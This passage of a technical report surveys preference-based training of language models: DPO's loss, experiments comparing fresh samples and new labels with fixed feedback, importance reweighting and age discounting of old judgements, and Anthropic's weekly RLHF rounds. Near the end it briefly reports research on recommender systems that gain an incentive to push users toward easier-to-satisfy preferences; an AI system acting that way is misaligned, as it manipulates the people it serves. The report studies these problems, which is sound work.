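### How direct preference optimization works

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. As Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, explain, the formula can be turned round to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

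$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The policy can therefore act as its own reward model. For a recorded pair in which a person chose response $c$ over response $d$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d)}\right)$$

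where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the gap into a probability that people prefer $c$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of $c$ and halves that of $d$. The ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of four, so the gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, and the policy implies that people prefer $c$ about 53% of the time. For the policy to imply 73%, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

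The loss depends on the probabilities of $c$ and $d$ only through their ratio, so halving the probability of $c$ and cutting that of $d$ to an eighth gives the same loss as doubling the first and halving the second. In the first case, both recorded responses become rarer, and the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may include some that nobody has judged. The policy doesn't generate responses during DPO training, so nothing in the process would reveal this shift.

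### New samples without new judgements

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much difference fresh samples make when online and offline algorithms use the same human preferences. It used four public datasets of comparisons: one of summaries, one of helpful answers, one of harmless answers, and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

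The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons in each dataset. They then used this "golden" model in place of people to relabel every recorded pair and, later, to evaluate the finished policies. This gave them a consistent measure of true quality.

The offline policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The online policy then generated two new responses to each prompt, the smaller model picked a winner, and the policy learned from that choice. In this report's terms, the experiment compared fixed feedback with a combination of fresh samples and fixed labels. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that targets a fixed gap between the winner and loser instead of widening it indefinitely.

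A policy can improve just by moving further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that point. They measured quality by how often the golden model preferred a policy's responses to those of a strong reference policy. Online and offline policies both improved at first, then got worse through overoptimization. At equal divergence, online policies were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The gap in peak quality was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online ones, so poor offline tuning is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage.

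This experiment used no new human judgements. All of the smaller preference model's information about what people wanted came from the recorded pairs. Online training therefore did better because it used the same information differently.

### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested five possible reasons, beginning with coverage. An online policy produces different responses as it changes during training, so it may simply learn from a wider range of text. To check, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. Although the responses and labels were exactly the same as the online policy's, the offline policy did little better on most datasets than it had with the original recorded data. On the Chatbot Arena data, however, it came close to the online result.

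The order of the saved pairs therefore mattered. Training on them in their original order would have repeated the online run step by step. With shuffling, a pair from the first hour may arrive in the last, when the policy no longer writes anything like either response and can learn little from it. A little shuffling did no harm, so samples don't have to come from the latest policy. Methods that reuse old samples with new weights depend on some such tolerance.

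The second possibility was that the recorded responses weren't good enough. To test this, the researchers used a finished online policy to generate both responses in every pair and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these high-quality responses barely improved the starting policy, which remained far worse than the policy that generated them. The standard theory of these methods predicts that the trained policy will be better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that this prediction fails here because the theory assumes that the data include every possible response.

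In further tests, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, even though those responses were worse. Making the two responses more different didn't help by itself. The policy may learn little from comparing two responses much better than its own, because neither contains the mistakes it makes.

The third candidate explanation was accuracy at picking the winning response in a pair. A separate preference model does predict the golden model's choices better than a policy used as its own reward model. Its training accuracy was about 70% to 90%, while the policy's peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that picked winners more accurately did not write better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, even though their accuracy on the recorded pairs was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. They had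 learned from pairs that kept changing, so they never became good at picking winners in any fixed set.

Offline training also lowered the probability of the recorded winners more than online training did. As the example with $c$ and $d$ showed, a policy can reduce this kind of loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The policy can therefore get better at ranking the recorded pairs without learning to write better responses.

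The fourth test used a simpler loss that only makes preferred responses more likely and ignores rejected ones. The gap disappeared on the Chatbot Arena data but remained on the other datasets tested. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage probably explains more of the gap than it did with IPO.

Finally, the researchers tried larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly but did not close. Policies trained on shuffled online data caught up faster on two of the three datasets, which again suggests that coverage explains more of the gap in larger models. Models with 11 billion parameters are small by present standards, so the gap could be narrower in today's largest models.

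Fresh samples help the policy make better use of its fixed labels, but they also move it toward responses for which those labels are a less reliable guide. The smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the recorded responses, and Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why quality eventually fell.

### Ten thousand new examples against a hundred thousand old ones

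In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how many recorded examples a smaller number of fresh ones could replace. They used DPO throughout to train Gemma-2b, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The recorded comparisons came from a pool of 264,000, of which people had judged about two thirds and versions of GPT-4 the rest. For the online runs, the model trained on 10,000 recorded pairs wrote five responses to each new prompt, and Pair-RM, a program that ranks responses, chose the best and worst.

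| Training | Chat benchmark | Knowledge and reasoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comparisons | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 recorded pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 recorded pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 recorded pairs, then 1,000 new ones | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 recorded pairs, then 5,000 new ones | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 recorded pairs, then 10,000 new ones | 14.6 | 55.32 |

The chat benchmark is a version of Arena-Hard in which GPT-4o compared the model's answers to 500 difficult requests with those of GPT-3.5. Training on a total of 20,000 examples gave nearly the same score on this benchmark as training on 100,000 recorded ones. The knowledge and reasoning benchmark, OpenLLM, averages several standard tests, and the new examples did not raise the model's score on it. Yu and colleagues think this is because the new pairs came from the model's own responses, which are unlikely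 to contain knowledge it lacks. The larger recorded dataset, which included responses from many other models, raised the score slightly.

The final version of their method trained on a larger set of recorded comparisons and then on 60,000 new pairs. The second step raised the small model's OpenLLM score by 0.6 points and that of an eight-billion-parameter model by 0.1. The larger model's score on the standard Arena-Hard test rose from 19.1 to 22.0. Fresh samples can therefore help a little outside chat, though much less than within it.

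The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. The new pairs had a different judge, and their prompts came from a single dataset that made up under a quarter of the recorded pool. Pair-RM was also built separately, so it may have supplied information that the 10,000 recorded pairs did not contain. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both sides used the same labels. The 1.9-point difference on the chat test corresponds to fewer than ten of the 500 requests.

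The saving looks larger when counted in human labels. If the random samples reflected the whole pool, the online run used about 6,600 human comparisons, while the run with 100,000 recorded pairs used about 66,000. But the saving comes from using an AI judge, and people might have judged the new pairs differently.

### The case for keeping offline methods

Yu and colleagues also found that developers could get more out of recorded comparisons than they often do. Training longer on a fixed dataset soon stopped helping, but a larger dataset raised that limit. None of the five methods they tried for selecting the best 10,000 pairs did as well as training on 100,000. A developer with access to large public datasets may therefore improve a model considerably before paying for new samples or labels.

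Hu and colleagues acknowledge evidence that online learning often gives better results, but argue that offline methods are still worth exploring, particularly those that go beyond DPO. They focus on the loss, proving that, under fairly mild conditions, DPO and a wide class of related methods cannot improve a model's answers to prompts it handles badly without also changing its answers to prompts it already handles perfectly.

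Suppose several answers are acceptable, and people's choices imply that the ideal policy gives three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Even if the starting model already matches this policy, DPO makes the first response more likely, because people still choose it over the second two times out of three. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under DPO gives the three responses 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first response more than 99.9% of the time.

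Hu and colleagues propose a different loss, EXPO, that leaves the starting model unchanged where it is already ideal. In their tests on small artificial problems, EXPO kept the right proportions, unlike DPO. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with EXPO had higher win rates than those trained with DPO.

This supports better offline training, but it doesn't answer Tang and colleagues, because the main experiments compare EXPO with other offline methods and so don't show whether a better loss can make up for the lack of fresh samples. Standard RLHF has the same ideal policy as DPO, so it would distort the 60–30–10 split in the same way, even with perfect reward estimates and constant new samples. This distortion is a problem only for developers who want a model to keep giving several good answers, since those who want the single most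 popular answer every time would consider it a success.

### Fixed, periodic and continual labels in 2026

None of the comparisons since 2019 described so far tested collecting new labels repeatedly. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Each prompt produced one choice between two responses.

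The choices came from a reward model that simulated a person. The model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. It scored the two responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and drew a choice at random with that probability. The researchers compared four ways of using these choices.

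| Arrangement | Responses offered for comparison | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Written by the starting model | The reward model learns from all the choices, then the policy trains against it |
| Periodic | Written by the latest policy, which changes every 25,600 choices | Both models start again each round and learn from all the choices so far |
| Continual | Two of 16 responses by the current policy, picked at random | Both models are adjusted after every 64 choices |
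| Continual, guided by uncertainty | The two of those 16 whose comparison looks most informative | Both models are adjusted after every 64 choices |

Under the fixed arrangement, the policy still generated new responses for the reward model to score, so every arrangement had fresh samples and the main difference was in the labels. The comparison is the same as Ziegler and colleagues', but with a much larger model and a simulated person.

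Periodic training gets better as the rounds get shorter, but retraining two models from scratch every time becomes expensive. The continual arrangements avoid this by making small adjustments. After each batch of 64 choices, the reward model takes a step towards predicting them. The policy then learns from pairs of its own responses. If the reward model predicts that response $y$ would beat response $y'$ with probability $p$, the strength of the push on $y$ is

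$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

A response with an 80% chance of winning gets a push of +0.3, and the other response gets −0.3. The small constant $\epsilon$ is then added to both.

Without that constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, the policy improved at first, then collapsed. Slower learning could delay the collapse, and the researchers could also stop early and keep an older version, but both options gave worse results. Without the nudge, the two pushes in each pair add up to zero. The nudge makes the total slightly positive, so on balance the model becomes more likely to write what it has just written. This may prevent the drift that Tang and colleagues saw, in which winners and losers both lost probability, though Asghari and colleagues don't test that explanation.

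A KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving away from a running average of its own recent versions, whereas the usual penalty ties the policy to the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy continually without a reward model. This did somewhat better than fixed labels but was not competitive with their main method.

To choose which pairs to ask about, the researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own prediction for every pair. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and the simulated person sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral.", because a choice between those two gives information about which answer is right.

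Choosing questions by disagreement had brought little or no benefit in the earlier Atari experiments. Here, all the candidates were the current policy's responses to the same prompt, which may have made disagreement a better guide. There were also 100 networks instead of three.

### Measured and projected savings

The researchers measured success by how often the simulated person preferred a policy's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the uncertainty-guided method matched what fixed labels achieved with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold.

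Asghari and colleagues say that periodic and continual training without the guidance also did much better than fixed labels, but they plot those results without stating how many choices each needed to reach the same quality. The headline figure can't show the benefit of periodic labels because the first round lasts for 25,600 choices. At 20,000, periodic training had not yet collected any judgements on an updated policy.

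Several differences besides the timing of the labels may have contributed to the tenfold saving. The continual methods trained the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the fixed method used a random pair. The continual methods also used the nudge and trained on extra prompts after each batch. The developers tuned every arrangement by trial and error and say they did not aim to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

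The paper's much larger figure, a saving of 1,000 times, is a projection. For each method, the researchers fitted a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The number $a$ sets where the curve starts to rise above 50%, and $b$ sets how fast it approaches 100%. According to these curves, a million choices guided by uncertainty would do as much as a billion fixed ones. Nobody trained on either amount, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest number of fixed choices in the experiment.

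Small errors in $b$ have a large effect when extrapolating this far. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 choices, reaching 1,000-fold at a million requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the guided method as for fixed labels. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods keep approaching a perfect win rate, whereas a real policy might stop improving because of its size or because the reward model has learned all it can.

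The measured saving might also be smaller with people. The simulated person answers at once and never gets tired, and its standard doesn't change as the policy improves. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means waiting for answers 313 times. If people took ten minutes over each batch, the waiting would add up to about 52 hours, and the labelling company would have to check their work while training continued. Ziegler and colleagues gave up on continual collection under those conditions.

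### AI judges in place of people

Researchers rely on an AI judge to study refreshed feedback because it removes the delay. Only the 2019 experiment had people label the new responses or grade the final models.

| Study | What the more refreshed arrangement added | Source of its new labels | Who or what judged the final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | New human labels | Paid labellers | Labellers from the same company |
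| Tang and colleagues | New samples | A model trained on the recorded comparisons | The golden model |
| Yu and colleagues | New samples and AI labels | Pair-RM | GPT-4o for chat, standard tests for knowledge |
| Asghari and colleagues | New simulated labels | A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |

In the 2026 experiment, the judge that supplied the training labels also graded the results. A policy that learned this judge's preferences would score well even where people disagreed with the judge, and a method that learns those preferences faster would also learn the judge's quirks faster. Ziegler and colleagues gave the same warning about using one group of labellers for both training and evaluation. They could see from the summaries, though, that the labellers had been rewarding copied text. A separate group of people could check the 2026 result by comparing responses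 from the policies trained with 20,000 guided choices and with 200,000 fixed ones.

Whether an AI judge can replace live labels depends partly on what it learned from. If it learned only from the developer's original comparisons, it is like any other reward model, and its labels on new responses contain no new information about what people want. A larger judge trained on other human feedback can add some. Asghari and colleagues chose a judge much larger than the policy for a related reason. They wanted its choices to be too complex for the policy to imitate easily, as human choices may be. A developer training the largest available model has no larger judge to use.

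Like any frozen reward model, a frozen judge can go out of date, even if it labels every new response immediately. If users grow tired of long answers, a judge trained on their choices from last year will keep rewarding long answers.

Asghari and colleagues suggest a way to keep people involved when responses become too complex to compare unaided. An AI system could judge which response is better and explain why, and a person would check the explanation. Each judgement would still take someone's time, but that person could correct the AI system when its standards no longer matched their own.

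## Reusing old feedback by reweighting it

New judgements take time and money, and many developers already have a large file of old ones. A developer can reuse the file by changing how much each judgement counts. A comparison might count several times if the policy still produces responses like the two compared, and hardly at all if it no longer does. If people have changed their minds, recent comparisons can count more.

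### Why unlimited old data can mislead

Theorists usually assume that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies the case where none is, because the reward model is too simple to fit people's judgements of every possible response. The reward function that best fits judgements of the old policy's responses is then generally not the one that best fits judgements of the new policy's responses.

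Suppose a reward model can judge summaries only by length, with a single parameter that sets whether longer summaries score higher or lower. People prefer 100-word summaries, which have a true reward of 1, to summaries of 50 or 150 words, which have a true reward of 0. The old policy writes 50-word summaries 60% of the time, 100-word summaries 30% of the time and 150-word summaries 10% of the time. Its responses therefore produce six times as many comparisons between 50- and 100-word summaries as between 100- and 150-word summaries, so the best-fitting reward model scores longer summaries higher.

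This rule helps at first because it moves the policy from short summaries to medium ones. But it keeps rewarding length, and eventually the policy writes short summaries 10% of the time, medium ones 30% and long ones 60%. The rule that best fits these summaries would be "shorter is better". Collecting a million more comparisons of the old policy's summaries would only fit the reward model more closely to the wrong rule.

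A more flexible reward model could learn that medium length is best. However, no model that gives each response a single score can fit every pattern of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. Each group is indifferent on the other two pairs. Overall, people prefer B to A, A to C and C to B, each two thirds of the time, so no ranking matches all three preferences. Even with unlimited data, the scores that fit best depend on which pairs were common in the data.

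Munos and colleagues therefore replace the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. They argue that such a model essentially doesn't depend on which policy generated the responses it was trained on. In the summary example, it could learn "medium beats short" and "medium beats long" as separate facts, though it would still need comparisons of both kinds.

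### The importance weight

Ackermann and colleagues keep the reward model and correct the balance of the data. The importance weight of a response is the new policy's probability of writing it divided by the old policy's. For a comparison between responses $c$ and $d$, the two weights multiply:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(d)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(d)}$$

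Short summaries went from 60% to 10%, so their weight is 1/6. Medium ones have a weight of 1 and long ones a weight of 6. A comparison of medium with long now counts six times, and a comparison of short with medium counts a sixth. The old file then has the same balance as a new set of comparisons would have, and the best fit becomes "shorter is better" without a single new label. (Deep COACH used the same ratio for single actions when it replayed old ratings.)

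The full calculation also includes the probability that people prefer $c$ to $d$, but this probability cancels because the method assumes it hasn't changed. Importance weighting therefore corrects for changes in the policy but not for changes in people's preferences.

### How large weights ruin the estimate

This example uses judgements of single responses instead of pairs to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer has 1,000 judgements of the old policy's responses. About 100 of them are of one response, whose probability has risen from 10% under the old policy to 40% under the new one, so each of those judgements gets a weight of four. The total probability of the other responses has fallen from 90% to 60%, so each judgement of them gets a weight of two thirds.

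Unequal weights make an average less reliable, because a few judgements have more influence on it. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted judgements that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is 500, so the correction costs the developer half the value of the file.

Suppose the response went from 0.1% to 40%. Each judgement of it counts 400 times, but the file contains only about one. If it contains exactly one, the effective sample size is about 6, and that label carries 40% of the total weight. If the person who gave it pressed the wrong button, the reward model learns the opposite of what people want. There is also a 37% chance that the file contains no judgements of the response, in which case reweighting can't teach the reward model anything about it.

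Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the weighted reward model's error that shows the same problem. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rises from 4 to 400, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

Weights easily become extreme for language models because they write a response in small pieces called tokens, and the response's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If training makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely. The weight for a comparison of two such responses is that number squared.

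### Retraining the reward model in rounds

In principle, the reward model needs new weights after every change to the policy. That would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues work in rounds:

1. The starting model writes pairs of responses, and a judge picks the better one in each pair.
2. A reward model learns from these comparisons, all with equal weight.
3. The policy trains on the reward model's scores for 100,000 samples.
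4. For every stored pair, a program calculates how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, compared with the starting model. A new reward model learns from the same pairs with these weights.
5. The policy continues training on the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures its distance from the policy at the end of the previous round, because that is where the new reward model should be accurate.

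The last two steps can repeat. In the summary example, "shorter is better" is a good rule only until the policy returns to medium-length summaries, so the reward model would soon need correcting again.

The researchers first tested this on a toy problem in which an action was a point in a square and the reward model was a tiny network. With standard training, the policy improved at first and then got worse, while the corrected version came close to the best policy in three rounds. The starting policy had spread its actions over most of the square, so the old data included examples from every area the policy moved to.

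They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and answer short chat requests. They used a large reward model in place of people to label about 278,000 pairs for training and later to compare each finished policy's responses with reference answers from the dataset.

| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Corrected reward model, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
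| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The percentages are win rates against the reference answers. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The method also beat two other baselines in every setting where the researchers tried them. One, WPO, weights DPO's pairs by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the old policy's. The other generates new responses and labels them automatically by treating answers that agree with each other as better. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes for the smallest model, compared with 549 for standard RLHF.

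These gains are large for summaries, but it isn't clear that the importance weights produced them. To control the variance, the researchers capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. This turns a raw weight of 4 into 1.001 and a raw weight of 400 into 1.002. Even a raw weight of $e^{-100}$ becomes about 0.9. The retrained reward models therefore learned from almost the same balance of data as the first one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening the weights brings back some of the error the weights were meant to remove, but argue that it helps when data are limited.

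Much of the improvement comes from another change, moving the reference point of the KL penalty. In single runs on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving only the reference point, with the original reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%, achieving about two thirds of the full gain. The remaining four points may come from the weights, but retraining the reward model could also have helped by itself. The experiment didn't include a version that retrained it with equal weights.

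### Reweighting direct preference optimization

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply the same weight to DPO. Near the start of training, DPO's loss restrains the policy much as a KL penalty would. They show that this restraint weakens as the policy's responses become less like the stored ones.

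Their method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its current importance weight. Ordinary DPO gives the same loss whether training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, or cut them to a half and an eighth of their original values. The importance weight is 1 in the first case and 1/16 in the second, so weighted DPO learns very little from a pair of responses that the policy has become much less likely to generate.

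Nguyen and colleagues found that the average weight did fall during training, and they compare this to stopping training early. They also cap the weights to limit the variance. The best cap they tried was about 2.7, so pairs that should count 4 times and 400 times would both count 2.7 times. The method therefore works mainly by reducing the influence of responses the model has become less likely to produce.

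They tested the weighted version on Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. In a summarization task with labels from a reward model and a weak KL penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version didn't decline, and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30.

Gains on conversation were smaller. With a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the weighted version's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time in GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the weighted version had a win rate of 6.3% and ordinary DPO 5.8%, but another method of restraining the policy reached 6.9%. On MT-Bench, the weighted version scored 5.44 and ordinary DPO 5.39.

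This experiment and the one with corrected reward models show that reweighting can improve on ignoring the problem. Neither included a policy trained on new labels from the same judge, so they don't show how much of the benefit of new labels reweighting recovers.

### When people change their minds

A different kind of weight is needed if the policy's responses are still relevant but people no longer judge them in the same way. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, weight each comparison by its age. Their method, non-stationary DPO, starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which a response's score can change over time. If people gave a label at step $t$ and the policy has to suit their preferences at step $T$, the label's DPO loss is multiplied by

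$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. (It discounts old labels here, whereas the discount factor $\gamma$ in earlier sections reduced the value of later rewards.) With $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest label has a weight of 1. A label 10 steps older has a weight of 0.60, and one 50 steps older has a weight of 0.08.

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor compares the atrium with the service corridor once a week for 100 weeks. She prefers the atrium for the first 80 weeks and the corridor for the last 20. Ordinary DPO counts 80 votes against 20 and favours the atrium. With the discount, the atrium's votes add up to 7.1 and the corridor's to 12.8, so the robot learns her current preference. However, it gives only a 65% chance that she would choose the corridor, because the old votes still count.

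If she had never changed her mind, the discount would have wasted information. The same weights give 100 equally good labels an effective sample size of about 39. A smaller $\gamma$ adapts faster but wastes more. Son and colleagues prove that, when preferences drift by a limited total amount, their method's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. For unchanging preferences, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks with the square root. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons when preferences drift, compared with four times as many when they don't.

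### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on three kinds of data with simulated drift over 100 steps. In one, the labels came from an international opinion survey and shifted gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly in over 60% of pairs, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, made little difference.

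In another dataset, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model to another. In the third, they shifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually. The discount helped most when the change was recent and affected most pairs, raising accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ordinary DPO does worst in these cases because nearly all its labels reflect the old preference.

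When preferences stayed the same, the discounted version matched ordinary DPO, and the researchers conclude that using it does no harm. But that test had 10,000 comparisons, so discounting still left an effective sample size of about 3,900, which was apparently enough. A developer who starts with a few hundred comparisons might have too few left. In a smaller artificial problem, lower values of $\gamma$ also needed more training steps to reach the same accuracy. The researchers used that problem to compare discounting with a sliding window, which drops all labels older than a certain age. The best window matched the final accuracy but learned more slowly, and results depended more on the choice of window than on the choice of $\gamma$.

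Choosing $\gamma$ was easier in the experiments than it would be in practice. For the helpfulness and safety data, the researchers calculated it from the step at which the preferences changed. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for a change at step 81. A developer with real labels wouldn't know when, or whether, people had changed their minds. The experiments also measured how often the policy picks the preferred response in a pair, and Tang and colleagues found that policies can get better at this without writing better responses.

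### Telling drift from noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how real people's judgements change. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

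For the least consistent participants, models trained on one session generally made more mistakes the older that session was. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions tested. It supports the idea that fixed labels go out of date, even within days.

The newest labels aren't necessarily the best. Many of the more consistent participants came to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. But they may instead have been tired, in which case their earlier answers are better and discounting old labels makes the model worse. For participants who answered erratically, an average over all the sessions would probably be more reliable than the latest session alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting suits legitimate changes of mind and that noise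 calls for other methods, but researchers often can't distinguish a change of mind from noise using only a record of choices.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the time a person takes to choose as additional evidence, since a quick answer can indicate a stronger preference than a slow one. It offers a theoretical argument that choices and response times together let a reward model adapt correctly to preferences it hasn't seen before. A developer can apply this to an old dataset only if the dataset includes response times.

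Even a recent, careful label may be unreliable. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually judge a response before they see its consequences, so advice can sound good at first and turn out badly a month later. Giving old labels less weight doesn't solve this, because even the newest label is made before the outcome is known. The paper recommends collecting judgements over time instead.

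The policy may also have caused the drift. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on recommender systems that gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a system has shifted its users' preferences in this way, discounting older labels gives the most weight to the labels it has influenced most.

### Behaviour that nobody judged

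All these methods reweight existing judgements, so they can't supply a judgement that people never gave. If the robot discovers the goods lift and no recorded comparison includes it, there is no judgement to reweight. In theory, importance weighting only requires the old policy to give every response some probability, as a language model does, but a response that is rare enough will still be missing from the recorded data.

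Age discounts have the same limit. If the supervisor changed her mind after giving all her labels, the discount still favours the newest ones, which are also out of date. Nguyen and colleagues' method makes no update for responses outside the old data, which they see as an advantage because it can't then push the policy further in a direction that nobody has checked. Pessimism offers similar protection, but neither approach shows whether an unjudged response is good.

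A developer can at least use the weights to decide when to collect new feedback, by calculating the effective sample size from the stored probabilities before retraining anything. If 1,000 judgements have an effective sample size of only six, a few dozen new judgements of the current policy's responses would probably be more useful than any reweighting of the old ones. A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the old feedback is sufficient, because the calculation includes only responses already in the file.

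## Records from deployed training systems

In most of the recent experiments with language models, a program supplied the new judgements. Companies that run chat assistants also collect new judgements from people, and a few have published the results. Their records involve real users and paid workers, sometimes in very large numbers. But a company rarely trains a second copy of its assistant on the old judgements alone, so if a new version is better, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new judgements rather than from other changes to the training. The companies also decide which figures to publish, and they often keep the underlying data private.

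### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Paid workers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful one. The comparisons came in three batches.

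| Batch | What wrote the replies | Comparisons for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First | The starting model | 44,000 |
| Second | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 |
| Third | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week for some five weeks | 22,000 |

Bai and colleagues found that reward models become less reliable at high scores, and they blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good replies. A policy trained to maximize the score produces more such replies for people to compare. In each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture and used it to train a new policy. They call this form of iterated feedback "online" training.

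Workers clearly preferred the final models to those trained without the third batch. However, the final models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison. They trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons in the first batch and another using a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. All other settings were the same, and workers again clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixture.

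This is good evidence that judgements of better replies help more than extra judgements of the starting model's replies. It is weaker evidence for repeated rounds, because a third of the mixture came from the second batch, which required only one early reward model and no RLHF. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better judges.

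Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF makes a model's replies less varied. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the two replies in a pair will be almost identical, and a choice between them provides little information for training the reward model. They partly addressed this by showing workers several models at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

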